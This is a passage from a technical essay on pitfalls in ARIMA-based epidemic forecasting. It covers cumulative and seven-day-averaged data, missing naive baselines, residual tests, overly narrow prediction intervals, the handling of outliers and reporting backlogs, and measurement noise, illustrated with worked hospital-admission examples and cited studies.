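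In the measles study, the regressions predicted a cumulative total made up mostly of old cases. Their fitted value for 1996 is about 75,700 cases, or nine tenths of the total 30 years later. Their shortfall of 1,723 cases on 1 May was 2% of the total but 95% of the new cases in 2026. Gondim and colleagues say that monitoring the cumulative total is uninformative here and propose monitoring the annual count instead. A threshold of about 500 cases a year separates the three outbreak years (667, 1,274 and 2,285 cases) from every other year since 1996, none of which exceeded 381. The threshold identifies outbreak years but does not forecast them, and it was calibrated on only three outbreaks.

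Provenza, Luna and Xavier (2023), in *Evaluating How the Social Restriction, the Government Response, the Health, and Economic Indices…*, tested 30 models, four of them ARIMA, on COVID-19 deaths in Brazil. They concluded that models of cumulative deaths produce better results than models of daily deaths. Part of that advantage must arise because most of a cumulative total is already known when the forecast is made.

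Cumulative data are more misleading when the fitting method assumes that errors are independent. If one week's report is 10 cases too high, every later total is also 10 too high. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) measured the effect by simulating 500 Ebola-like outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise. They fitted a transmission model with no random element once to new cases and once to cumulative cases. The estimates of the basic reproduction number (the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible) were about right on average with either series. With cumulative data, however, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

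King and colleagues give three reasons for the false precision. The fitting method ignored the dependence between successive errors, the smooth totals made the reporting noise look smaller than it was, and the model left out chance in transmission, so forecast uncertainty grew too slowly with the horizon. The first reason applies less to ARIMA, because differencing turns totals back into new cases before estimation, unless the analyst takes logs of the total first. The measles regressions also lacked the protection of differencing. One of them estimated the noise at 0.11 times the level a standard count model implies, which Gondim and colleagues trace to the use of cumulative counts.

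King and colleagues recommend never fitting a model to cumulative data. If an agency publishes only totals, the analyst can difference them. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* did this for the 2014 Ebola epidemic, when the World Health Organization's updates came two to nine days apart, by dividing the new cases between two updates by the number of days. Switching from new cases to totals also improves percentage errors, correlations and R², but it doesn't change the absolute error or the WIS of next week's forecast, because the known part of the total shifts the forecast and the outcome equally.

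### Seven-day averages

Smoothing has a similar effect. Successive seven-day averages share six of their seven days, so they are correlated even if the daily counts are pure noise. Suppose daily admissions vary independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The best forecast for any day is 100, with an error standard deviation of 20. Yet the seven-day average has an autocorrelation of 6/7, or 0.86, at a lag of one day. This falls by 1/7 with each further day of lag and reaches zero at seven days. An ARIMA model fitted to the averages treats the correlation caused by this overlap as a predictable pattern in the epidemic.

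The forecasts of the seven-day average then look excellent at short horizons. Six of the days in tomorrow's average have already happened, so only a seventh of the error in forecasting the new day affects the average, and the standard deviation of the best forecast's error is 2.9. A 95% interval for the average would be about 100 ± 6 in a typical case, while the interval for the admissions a hospital has to handle tomorrow would be 100 ± 39. The average seven days ahead shares no days with today's, so the standard deviation of the error rises to 7.6.

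Centred averages are worse because each value includes counts from the three days after its date. A test that uses them therefore gives the model part of the outcome it is supposed to forecast. An analyst can handle the weekday pattern by fitting a SARIMA model to the raw daily counts or by adding them into separate weekly totals. If only averages are available, accuracy less than seven days ahead is weak evidence of forecasting skill, and the naive baseline should use the same averages.

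### One test date and no baseline

De Lima and colleagues tested all their models on the same six days. In the state of Piauí, the error in the total never exceeded 3.4%. In Roraima, the same software produced a forecast 102% too high on the sixth day, because its model repeated the last daily increase, 291 cases, while actual increases averaged 73. A paper about Piauí alone would have made ARIMA look very accurate. Testing 27 places is weaker evidence than it seems, since most of them were in the same phase of the epidemic.

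*An Overview of Forecast Analysis with ARIMA Models during the COVID-19 Pandemic* compares forecasts from a model trained on data from Recife up to 10 May 2020 with reported cases until mid-September. It lists the strengths of ARIMA models as accurate short-term forecasts, support for immediate decisions and usefulness as a complement to long-term methods. The weaknesses it lists are difficulty with long-term trends, especially when the data shift, and dependence on a past that may not resemble the future. The early forecasts for Recife were good, but by the end the error had grown substantially and the model had missed the slowdown in cases. This failure was probably settled before the software compared any orders, because with d = 2 the long-run forecast of every candidate model was a straight line. A test covering only the first three weeks would not have revealed the problem.

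The measles study shows that a single test date can also mislead about which model is better. The ARIMAX model predicted the 2026 total better than the regressions did, with an error of 1,416 cases against 1,723. Gondim and colleagues thought one partial year was too little evidence, so they added the rolling forecasts, in which the regressions had the smaller average error but the ARIMAX model made fewer very large misses. The 2026 comparison also has a problem that workshop slides from DHIS2, a health information platform, call the forecaster's dilemma. A model that always predicts an extreme event looks best when the test consists only of extreme events, so choosing a model by its 2026 error would favor models that predict them too often.

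Testing on one date remains common. *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, a systematic review, found that only three of 19 population-level forecasting studies reported an explicit test on later data. *EpiCastBench* (2026), a benchmark of 15 models, still uses a fixed forecast origin.

Leaving out the naive baseline also hides whether a model forecasts better than repeating the previous year's count. For measles in 2026, that baseline is 2,285 cases. With 1,814 cases already reported by 1 May, any plausible final count is closer to 2,285 than to 398 or 91, so the baseline beat all four models. It would have done badly in 2015 and 2020, the years after earlier outbreaks. Gondim and colleagues do not report its rolling error, so it is unclear whether any of their models beats it over ten years.

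Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *SpatialEpiBench*, ran rolling tests on 11 epidemic datasets with more elaborate models that use information from neighbouring regions. Most of these also did worse than repeating the last value, at horizons from one day to one month, including during outbreaks. Lyu and colleagues note that earlier studies in this field often relied on a single split between training and test data.

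### A passed residual test

The ARIMAX model that forecast 398 measles cases passed its Ljung–Box test easily, with p-values of 0.51 at one lag, 0.94 at five and 0.999 at ten. These p-values do not account for the two autoregressive coefficients, but subtracting those from the degrees of freedom would lower the ten-lag value only to 0.99.

Even the naive baseline can pass the Ljung-Box test. Its one-step errors are the weekly growth rates, and if these are independent of each other, the test finds no pattern. A model that passes may therefore forecast no better than repeating the last value. Passing is even easier with a short series, since with 30 annual observations a single autocorrelation has to exceed about 0.36 to stand out from chance. The result also depends on how many lags the analyst includes, and Hyndman (2014) notes in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test* that there is very little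 practical advice on choosing that number.

Some papers infer even more from the Ljung–Box test. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Incidence of Notifiable Infectious Diseases* took passed tests as a sign that the residuals were normally distributed, which the test does not check. Skewed residuals with occasional huge values can pass it and would make the usual prediction intervals wrong.

*Residual diagnostics*, another textbook section, points out that several methods can pass residual tests on the same data, and advises against using these tests to choose a method. A failed test is more useful because it shows that the errors still contain a pattern that another term might capture.

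### Intervals that leave out uncertainty

Standard prediction intervals account only for future random shocks, so they tend to be too narrow. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, reports that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models contained between 71% and 87% of outcomes in held-out data.

Hyndman gives one case where the uncertainty about a coefficient is easy to include, an ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant c, which forecasts steady growth on the log scale. With 11 weekly counts, the analyst has 10 growth rates. The estimate of c is their average and has variance σ²/10, where σ² is the variance of the innovations. The forecast four weeks ahead contains 4c, so the variance of the estimate adds 16σ²/10 to the 4σ² from future innovations. The standard deviation rises from 2σ to 2.37σ, which makes the interval 18% wider than one that ignores the uncertainty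 about c. With 50 growth rates, it is only 4% wider.

Choosing the orders of an ARIMA model adds uncertainty that no simple formula covers. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) measures this effect with 10,000 series simulated from an ARIMA(1,1,1), each with 90 observations for fitting and 10 for testing. When the software was given the correct orders, its prediction intervals had coverage just below the stated 80% and 95%. When auto.arima chose the orders, coverage was clearly lower, and the gap widened at longer horizons. The post suggests that choosing the wrong number of differences causes much of the shortfall. These conditions were favourable, because the data came from an unchanging ARIMA process and each series had 90 observations for fitting, more than many epidemic series contain.

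The measles study shows two further ways to misread an interval. Gondim and colleagues report that the cumulative totals for 2025 and 2026 fell inside every model's 95% band, so neither year would have been flagged as unusual by that test. For the regressions, the 2025 result was almost inevitable because the indicator made them reproduce that year's total. Their upper limit for 2026 is exactly 84,565, the total already reported by 1 May, because the analysts had raised the forecasts to that figure. The Poisson regression's lower limit is 563 cases below its original forecast. An upper limit the same distance above that forecast would be near 83,400, more than 1,100 cases short of the reported total.

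The ARIMAX interval included the outcome without help, but its upper limit corresponds to about 3,160 cases in 2026, eight times the forecast. An outcome falling inside such a wide interval is weak evidence that the model is accurate, yet *Spatio-temporal evolution and trend prediction*, an ARIMA study of annual Chinese data, judged accuracy partly by whether the actual values fell inside the model's own 95% interval.

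One remedy is to simulate alternative versions of the training data and fit a new model to each, as described in *Uncertainty Quantification*, a set of course notes. If the software also chooses the orders afresh each time, the spread of the resulting forecasts includes the uncertainty about both the coefficients and the orders. Another remedy is to collect the errors from a rolling test at each horizon and build the interval from their percentiles. These errors are preferable to those from the original fit because, as *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) explains, forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to old data suggests. This method also allows for changes in the epidemic, as far as past changes resemble future ones, but it needs at least 40 errors per horizon before even one is expected to fall beyond each end of a 95% interval.

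### How much of this is ARIMA's fault

The evidence supports blaming most of these mistakes on the analyst rather than on ARIMA. King and colleagues got their 25% coverage from a mechanistic model. The measles forecast that fell furthest short came from count regressions, and the ARIMAX model did better in that test. In Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, the models that did worse than repeating the last value were mostly far more complex than ARIMA.

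ARIMA has also done well on the same measles outbreak with finer data. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared an automatically chosen ARIMA model with markets where people bet on the cumulative US count each month from January to April 2026. The ARIMA model scored better in all four months and on every scoring rule, with logarithmic scores about 34% better on average, although the bettors could use the same counts and any news. Four months is a short test, but annual data probably explain much of the failure in Gondim and colleagues' study, because a model with one observation a year cannot use what happened between January and April.

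Because ARIMA models are easy to fit, mistakes can go unnoticed. Someone who builds a transmission model has to look up an incubation period and a generation interval, and may notice if the fitted reproduction number for influenza comes out at 15. An ARIMA model fitted to smoothed or cumulative data can return a φ of 0.9 and a narrow forecast band, neither of which looks wrong. It is reasonable to discount the accuracy figures in much of the COVID-era ARIMA literature but keep the method, which did respectably in the rolling comparisons against other models.

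### A checklist

- Fit and score new cases, not running totals or overlapping averages.
- Forecast from many past dates, including some before a peak and some after it, and repeat every modelling choice using only the data up to that date.
- Report the error of the naive baseline for the same dates and horizons.
- Give absolute errors or the WIS alongside any percentage, correlation or R².
- Count how many outcomes fell inside the 80% and 95% intervals at each horizon, and report how wide the intervals were.
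- Use a failed residual test to improve the model, and never cite a passed one as evidence of accuracy.
- State the orders, the transformation, the training window and any outbreak indicators, and say whether the indicators would have been known at the time.

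## How outliers distort the fit and the forecast

An analyst can follow every item on that checklist and still publish a bad forecast because one count is wrong. Suppose the hospital network with 100, 130 and 165 influenza admissions had instead reported 225 in the last week, because one hospital entered a backlog of 60 admissions from months earlier. The ARIMA(1,1,0) model with φ = 0.6 would treat the step from 130 to 225 as growth of 0.549 on the log scale, although true growth was 0.238. The forecast would therefore start too high and grow too fast.

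| Median forecast | Correct last count, 165 | Last count with backlog, 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 190 | 313 |
| Week 2 | 207 | 381 |
| Week 3 | 218 | 429 |
| Eventual plateau | 236 | 512 |

Because the last count is 36% too high, next week's forecast is 64% too high and the forecast plateau is more than twice what it should be. The 95% interval for next week runs from 233 to 420 patients, which excludes the 190 that the model would have predicted from the correct count.

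Suppose 190 patients do arrive and the hospitals report them correctly. The change from 225 to 190 looks like a decline, so the forecast for the following week is 172. With the correct history it would have been 207. A planner who trusted the model would have called in extra staff one week and sent them home the next, while admissions rose steadily. A week later, both counts used in the forecast are correct, and the false decline no longer affects it.

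### Four types of outlier

A backlog affects one count and leaves later ones alone, but other disturbances last. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, distinguish four types by what happens after the outlier begins. On the log scale, the reported value k weeks after the start is

reported z = undisturbed z + ω × c(k)

where ω is the size of the outlier and c(k) its pattern over time:

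- For an additive outlier, c is 1 in the first week and 0 afterwards.
- For a level shift, c stays at 1 permanently.
- For a temporary change, c(k) = δᵏ, so the effect fades by a constant proportion. Chen and Liu recommend δ = 0.7.
- For an innovational outlier, c(k) = ψₖ, the weight with which the model passes any innovation on to later weeks.

In backshift notation, an additive outlier has the pattern 1, a level shift 1/(1 − B), a temporary change 1/(1 − δB), and an innovational outlier θ(B)/[φ(B)(1 − B)ᵈ], where φ(B) and θ(B) are the autoregressive and moving-average parts of the model. A temporary change becomes an additive outlier when δ = 0 and a level shift when δ = 1. Only the innovational outlier's pattern depends on the ARIMA model.

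The table shows the effect of an outlier the size of the backlog (ω = 0.31, or 36%) on the hospital model. The errors are measured relative to the forecast of an analyst who knows the outlier's type and size.

| Type | Epidemic example | Effect on the log count, weeks 0 to 3 | Error in the forecast made in week 0 for week 1 | Error in the forecast made in week 1 for week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
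| Additive outlier | a hospital enters a backlog | ω, 0, 0, 0 | +64% | −17% |
| Temporary change | news of a death sends mildly ill people to hospital for a few weeks | ω, 0.7ω, 0.49ω, 0.34ω | +32% | +1% |
| Level shift | more hospitals join the network | ω, ω, ω, ω | +20% | 0 |
| Innovational outlier | a new variant speeds up transmission | ω, 1.6ω, 1.96ω, 2.18ω | 0 | 0 |

The innovational outlier causes no error because it behaves like any other random shock in the model, only larger. The level shift distorts the forecast for one week, when the model treats the jump as the start of growth. After that, differencing removes the shift. A model without differencing would recover much more slowly, because its forecasts return towards an average that mostly reflects the old level.

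The four types cannot always be told apart. Agostinelli (2024) points out in *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"* that different sets of outliers can generate exactly the same series. In a first-order autoregressive model with coefficient φ, an additive outlier of size h has the same effect as an innovational outlier of size h followed by another of size −φh. Analysts choose the additive version because one mistake is a simpler explanation than two shocks that happen to cancel, but the data alone cannot rule out the two shocks.

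### Carry-over and bias

*The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models* (Ledolter, 1989) separates two ways in which an ignored additive outlier increases forecast error. The outlier carries over into the forecast because the forecast is a weighted sum of past values, including the faulty one. It also biases the estimated coefficients and inflates the estimate of σ.

How long carry-over lasts depends on the model. The hospital model uses only the last two counts, so carry-over ends after two forecasts. With exponential smoothing at θ = −0.4, the same backlog would make the next forecast only 20% too high, but a small part of the error would remain for several weeks because every past count keeps some weight. A model that responds quickly to real growth is also more sensitive to outliers that look like growth.

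An outlier anywhere in the record can distort the forecast by biasing the estimate of φ. An additive outlier in the log counts creates two false growth rates, a jump and then a drop of the same size, which make growth look less persistent. Suppose the 36% backlog had happened in the middle of a record with 40 weekly growth rates. On average, the estimate of φ would fall from 0.6 to about 0.47, and next week's forecast would be 185 admissions instead of 190, even though the recent counts were correct. If a backlog had doubled one week's count, the estimate would fall to about 0.15. As the outlier grows, the estimate approaches −0.5, which would mean that half of every rise reverses the next week.

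Pena (1984), in *Influential Observations in Time Series*, showed this bias in simulated series of 50 observations without differencing. The true φ was 0.7, and the outlier was four times the standard deviation of the series. The estimate fell to 0.58 in one simulation and to 0.43 in another, which used different random numbers and placed the outlier three positions earlier. The bias therefore depends on the neighbouring values as well as on the outlier's size. Innovational outliers had little effect, changing the estimate from 0.9 to 0.89 in one simulation and from 0.3 to 0.38 in another.

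Ledolter found that the increase in forecast error is rather small unless the outlier lies close to the forecast origin, so an old outlier leaves the point forecasts largely unaffected. The prediction intervals are sensitive to additive outliers even when the point forecasts are not, because every outlier inflates σ. If the doubled week lies far in the past, the median forecast for next week falls by 10%, from 190 to 171. But σ rises from 0.15 to about 0.24, and the 95% interval widens by almost 50%, from 142–255 to 107–274. The wider interval is less useful to a hospital deciding how many beds to open.

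Chen and Liu measured both kinds of distortion for all four types of outlier. They simulated series of 100 observations from an autoregressive model with φ = 0.6 and σ = 1 and put one outlier of five standard deviations at observation 40. The table gives the average estimates over 500 series, before and after their correction procedure.

| Type of outlier | φ, ignoring the outlier | φ, after correction | σ, ignoring the outlier | σ, after correction |
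|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.49 | 0.59 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Innovational | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.23 | 0.93 |
| Temporary change | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Level shift | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1.42 | 1.04 |

All four outlier types inflate σ, but only the level shift makes the series look much more persistent than it is. An analyst who saw a φ of 0.90 might difference a series that didn't need it. The correction removed only part of this bias.

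Old level shifts matter more for forecasts than old additive outliers. Level shifts and temporary changes both have lasting effects. *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) concludes that leaving them untreated makes point forecasts considerably less accurate, by an amount that depends on the ARIMA model and on when the change happened. They also significantly affected the width of the forecast intervals, whatever the timing or model.

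A level shift may have made an ARIMA model less accurate for scarlet fever in China, where average incidence was higher in 2011–2012 than in the six years before. *Applications and Comparisons of Four Time Series Models in Epidemiological Surveillance Data* reports larger errors for ARIMA on this disease than for exponential smoothing, a decomposition method and a machine-learning method. It attributes the difference to the level shift and suggests that the other three methods may be better when one is present. One disease with eight years of data is weak evidence for that advice, and adding a term for the new level might have made the ARIMA model as accurate as the others.

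### Finding outliers and estimating their size

Outliers are easier to recognise in a model's residuals than in the counts, because each type leaves its own pattern there. In the hospital model, an additive outlier of size ω adds ω to the first residual, −1.6ω to the next and 0.6ω to the one after. A level shift adds ω and then −0.6ω, and a temporary change adds ω, −0.9ω and −0.03ω. An innovational outlier affects only one residual.

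To estimate the size of a suspected outlier, the software regresses the residuals e on the pattern x for that type:

estimated ω = (sum of e × x) / (sum of x²)

The test statistic is this estimate divided by its standard error, σ/√(sum of x²). If its absolute value exceeds a critical value C, the software flags an outlier.

The hospital model's residual for the backlog week is 0.391, because the forecast was 152 admissions and the count was 225. The next count, a correct 190, gives a residual of −0.498. If the count after that is a correct 207, the test statistics for an outlier that began in the backlog week, with σ = 0.15, change as follows.

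| Type tested | After the 225 | After the 190 | After the 207 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Temporary change | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Level shift | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Innovational outlier | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

One more week of data is enough to show that something was wrong, but not to identify the type of outlier. Two weeks later, the evidence modestly favours an additive outlier. With the count of 190 included, its estimated size is 0.334, which corrects the suspect count from 225 to 161, close to the true 165. Chen and Liu note that this corrected value is interpolated from the neighbouring counts without using the suspect count, so treating a count as an additive outlier amounts to treating it as missing.

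In practice the analyst knows neither φ nor σ beforehand, and the outliers distort both. Several outliers together can also inflate σ so much that none of them stands out, an effect that statisticians call masking. Chen and Liu therefore alternate between detection and estimation:

1. Fit the ARIMA model to the reported series and calculate the residuals.
2. Compute the test statistic for every date and every type, and take the largest. If it exceeds C, remove the estimated effect and search again until nothing exceeds C.
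3. Refit the model to the corrected series and repeat the search until it finds no more outliers.
4. Estimate the sizes of all the flagged outliers together in one regression, and drop any whose statistic has fallen below C.
5. Correct the original series for the remaining outliers and refit the model. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until σ hardly changes.
6. Search the original series once more with the final coefficients and estimate the outlier sizes again.

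The first three steps essentially follow a procedure that Ruey Tsay proposed in 1988. The later steps matter when outliers lie close together, because correcting them one at a time can bias the estimates of their sizes. Outliers can also inflate σ and so go undetected. To prevent this, the software can calculate σ from the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme residuals barely change.

Chen and Liu recommend a detection threshold of C = 3 for series of 100 to 200 observations, 2.5 to 2.9 for shorter series, and more than 3 for longer ones. In their simulations with φ = 0.6 and C = 3, the procedure identified both the date and the type of an additive outlier in 64% of series when the outlier's size was three standard deviations, and in 99% when it was five. For level shifts, the figures were 22% and 89%. The procedure wrongly flagged an average of about 0.3 observations per series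 of 100. Lowering C to 2.25 raised that average to more than four, and the over-corrected series gave a σ of about 0.7 when the true value was 1, which would make forecast intervals too narrow.

The procedure assumes that the innovations are normally distributed. When Chen and Liu used skewed noise, it still found the extreme values but could not tell outliers from ordinary large values. This is a serious limitation for epidemic counts, where occasional large jumps may be expected. Runs of outliers, such as three weeks of partial reporting, are also difficult. In *Leave-k-out Diagnostics for Time Series*, Bruce and Martin propose handling these by deleting several neighbouring observations at once and measuring how much the fit changes.

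Analysts can do this easily with the R package tsoutliers, which implements Chen and Liu's approach and can run together with automatic model selection. The package, described in CRAN's *Detection of Outliers in Time Series*, adds a fifth outlier type, the seasonal level shift. As with auto.arima, the drawback is that the software returns a corrected series without any information about what happened in the hospitals.

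### When the latest count is the suspect one

An outlier does the most damage at the last observation, where software can also determine the least about it. Only one residual is available there, and all four patterns start with the same value, so the four estimates of ω are identical, as are the test statistics of 2.6 in the table above. Chen and Liu conclude that the type of an outlier at the end of a series cannot be determined from the data.

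The type of outlier assumed still determines the forecast. The next table applies the hospital model to the unexpected part of the 225, treating it as a different type in each row.

| Treatment of the last count | Forecast, week 1 | Forecast, week 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 167 | 183 |
| Temporary change | 220 | 209 |
| Level shift | 247 | 271 |
| Innovational outlier, or no correction | 313 | 429 |
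| Subtracting the 60 known backlog cases | 190 | 218 |

All of these forecasts use the same counts and coefficients. If 225 people really were admitted that week, the additive correction would halve the forecast just as a surge began. If the hospital was clearing a backlog, leaving the count uncorrected would make the forecast more than 120 patients too high. Even then, the additive correction would not be exact, because it attributes the whole forecast error to the backlog, including the 13 admissions by which the true count exceeded its forecast.

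In a companion paper on forecasting, Chen and Liu (1993) suggest using a lower critical value near the forecast origin, because an undetected outlier distorts forecasts most there. In the hospital example, the 225 would be flagged at C = 2.5 but not at C = 3. In *Outliers in Time Series*, a study of US Census Bureau data, Burman and Otto (1988) corrected outliers fully when the test statistic was above 3 and partly when it was between 2.5 and 3. Their rule would remove about a fifth of the surprise and lower next week's forecast from 313 to 273, which is still far too high if the cause was a backlog.

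Chen and Liu see the problem as a reason to combine statistical forecasts with judgement. In a hospital network, that can mean phoning to ask whether anyone entered old records. If nobody can answer before the forecast is due, it is more honest to publish both versions and explain why they differ than to use a threshold to choose one.

### Whether to clean the data

Burman and Otto tested whether correcting outliers improves forecasts, using 60 monthly economic series such as retail sales and housing starts. They withheld the last three years, forecast one to three months ahead from 12 successive dates, and compared models fitted to the original data with models fitted to corrected data. They reported that correction left the average error the same or lower in 31 of the 44 series with outliers.

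The gains were modest, mostly a few per cent. The detailed results for 45 series are also less favourable than the summary. Correction reduced the error in 26 series, raised it by up to 1% in four and raised it by more than 1% in 15, although the discussion gives the last number as eight. Neither the number of outliers nor the improvement in fit predicted which series would benefit. The comparison also favoured correction, because Burman and Otto measured the forecasts against outcomes that they had corrected for outliers. That is reasonable for forecasting the underlying trend of retail sales, but a hospital has to treat every patient who arrives, including those in counts that a statistical test would correct as outliers.

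Epidemics also differ from retail sales in that the extreme values are often the ones that matter. *Statistical modeling of COVID-19 trends*, published in 2025, ran an outlier search on cumulative US cases for 2020 and flagged 8 November, 15 November and 13 December. The total rose by about a million between the first two dates, at the start of the winter wave. For a longer series up to 2023, the paper reports that the flagged dates closely match the spread of new variants, including Omicron. This is weak evidence about variants, because the match was made afterwards and the search used running totals. But the surges were real, and replacing those values with more typical ones would have deleted part of the epidemic. The study kept them and used them to explain why its ARIMA forecasts had failed.

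In outbreak detection, ARIMA models are used to find outliers. *Global influenza surveillance systems to detect the spread of influenza-negative influenza-like illness* fitted ARIMA models to reports of flu-like illness in patients who had tested negative for influenza, and looked for outliers that might be early, unrecognised COVID-19. The study lists other possible causes, including changes in who sought care, disrupted reporting, other viruses and a poorly fitting model. The statistical test could not distinguish between these causes, though they need opposite treatment in a forecast.

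Automatic cleaning is still common. *COFFEE* (2021) describes a COVID-19 forecasting system that runs five outlier detection algorithms on daily cases, allows for weekday patterns, and bases every later step on the adjusted counts. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) cleaned daily US death counts by replacing any value more than three standard deviations from a six-week rolling mean with the mean itself. If deaths had averaged 20 a day with a standard deviation of 5, this rule would reset a day with 40 deaths to about 20, whether the cause was a data dump or the first day of a steep rise. The goal was to measure the noise in the counts for a simulation, and losing a few days of real growth harms that measurement less than it would harm a forecast.

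Extreme forecasts pose the same dilemma. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) considers screening them out before combining the teams' forecasts, but warns that this could remove the only models that predicted exponential growth. In July 2021, a single team in the US hub predicted the rapid rise at the start of the Delta wave. A few weeks later, the same model had the worst score because it predicted continued growth as the wave declined. The hub instead used the median of the forecasts, which limits the influence of an extreme forecast without requiring anyone to decide whether it is wrong.

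Even when a count is known to be wrong, replacing it with a typical value may not be the right correction. *Comparing and Integrating US COVID-19 Data from Multiple Sources with Anomaly Detection* (2020) argues that COVID-19 outliers usually have specific causes, such as a large batch of test results or a new reporting standard, and so need different corrections from the usual ones. The cases in a batch are real but belong to earlier dates. Wu, Hosking and Ravishanker (1993), in *Reallocation Outliers in Time Series*, model this pattern as a block of unusually low and high values with the same total as in an undisturbed series.

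The distinction changes the hospital forecast. If the 60 late admissions had come from the two previous weeks, 30 from each, the true counts would be 130, 160 and 165. Growth would have almost stopped, and the forecast for next week would be 168. Subtracting the 60 from the last count without adding them to the earlier weeks gives 190. An analyst should therefore find out the dates of the late records as well as their number.

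On this evidence, correcting a count seems sensible when someone can say what went wrong, but less so when the only evidence is a large test statistic. Burman and Otto took a similar view and showed that looking for causes is practical. They checked an official list of economic events and weather records, and linked 37 of 44 persistent outliers in the construction data to extreme weather. Old outliers with no known cause can often stay in the series if the forecaster tests the model on held-out data with and without correcting them. Burman and Otto doubt that anyone can safely ignore outliers in the latest year.

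### Event indicators and robust estimates

A known event can enter the model as an indicator variable, which leaves the original counts unchanged. For a backlog, the indicator is 1 in the week of the backlog and 0 otherwise. For a lasting change, such as a new testing rule, it is 1 from the change onward, including in the forecast. If the number of late records is known, subtracting them is better, because an indicator would discard the other information in that week's count.

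When a new virus spreads among pigs, veterinary laboratories receive more samples from sick animals that test negative for the known viruses. *Monitoring emerging pathogens using negative nucleic acid test results from endemic pathogens* tracked these negative results with a SARIMA model. After porcine epidemic diarrhoea virus reached US herds in April 2013, an outlier search found step changes on 1 June and 14 October, as testing increased. The researchers added the outbreak to the model as an event and included the negative results from tests for the new virus. Forecasts improved, and the updated model served as the baseline for detecting the next new virus. Because the researchers made both changes, the improvement cannot be credited to the event variable alone.

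When the cause of the outliers is unknown, another option is to estimate the coefficients with a method that limits the influence of extreme values. *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios* (2026) proposes such an estimator for the autocorrelations. These methods can help a great deal, but their results differ. Agostinelli simulated 1,000 observations from a model whose first coefficient was 0.5 and σ was 1, then replaced every seventh value with a 4. One robust method, whose default filter flagged none of the false values, estimated the coefficient at 0.31 and σ at 1.84. With a filter that flagged all 143 false values and 57 good ones, the estimates were 0.50 and 0.93. Agostinelli concludes that no completely satisfactory robust procedure for time series exists yet.

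Robust estimation of φ and σ also does not prevent carry-over. Even if φ is estimated perfectly at 0.6, a forecast that starts from the uncorrected 225 is still 313. Mechanistic models have the same weakness because they must also start from recent data. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) reports that data anomalies caused unrealistic forecasts in a Bayesian mechanistic model that ranked among the top five in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

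## How reporting delays and unmodelled noise limit accuracy

A backlog distorts one count, but most counts contain some smaller error, such as a patient entered a day late or an infection missed by a laboratory. ARIMA models have no separate term for these errors. Random errors make an epidemic look less persistent than it is, and missing reports make the latest week's count too low.

### Observation noise and process noise

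Suppose a hospital network reports 15 more influenza admissions than expected. If a large wedding caused them, those patients have infected other people, and admissions will stay higher for some time. This is process noise, a random change in the epidemic itself. If a clerk instead entered 15 old records by mistake, the next count is unaffected. This is observation noise, the difference between the reported count and the quantity it is meant to measure.

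Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, distinguish process noise from observation noise only by whether the effect carries over to the next measurement, so the classification depends on how often someone measures. A disturbance that lasts three days is process noise in daily counts but mostly observation noise in weekly ones.

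An ARIMA model has one innovation term for both, so it carries the clerk's mistake forward in the same way as the wedding.

### How noise hides persistence

The effect is easiest to see in a series that varies around a stable level, such as the log count of an endemic disease. Let x be the true deviation from that level and v the observation noise:

x(t) = φ x(t−1) + ε(t)

reported deviation = x(t) + v(t)

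Noise in one week is unrelated to noise in the next, so it adds to the variance of the reported series but not to the covariance between weeks. If a share s of the variance comes from true incidence, whose correlation from one week to the next is φ, the correlation between reports k weeks apart is s × φᵏ. With φ = 0.9 and s = 0.8, the correlation at one week is 0.72. An analyst who fits an AR(1) model, which has only one autoregressive term, will estimate φ at about 0.72 and assume that deviations shrink by that factor every week.

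| Weeks ahead | Share of a deviation carried forward by the fitted AR(1) | Correct share, given the latest count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 52% | 65% |
| 4 | 27% | 52% |
| 8 | 7% | 34% |

The one-week forecast is the best possible from the latest count alone. Longer-range forecasts are wrong because the model discounts for noise again every week, when it should do so only once. If a network that usually admits 100 patients reports 150, the fitted model predicts 112 four weeks later, but the correct forecast is 124.

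More data do not remove the bias that measurement noise causes in the estimated autoregressive coefficient. Dedecker, Samson and Taupin (2011), in *Estimation in autoregressive model with measurement error*, simulated series with a true coefficient of 0.5 and noise whose variance was half that of the signal. The ordinary estimate averaged about 0.33 with either 1,000 or 10,000 observations. When the noise variance was three times that of the signal, the estimate fell to about 0.12.

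Zhang and Yi (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Error-Contaminated Time Series Data under Autoregressive Models*, prove that if reports are a constant fraction of the truth multiplied by a random error, the constant fraction does not affect the estimate of φ. Missing 60% of infections every week therefore does not distort the estimate, but missing 50% one week and 70% the next does. Their formula also implies that the same percentage error distorts the estimate more when the true counts vary less. For a series with an average of 100 cases, a true φ of 0.9 and random errors of 10%, the estimate of φ is 0.86 if the true counts have a standard deviation of 50, and 0.71 if their standard deviation is 20.

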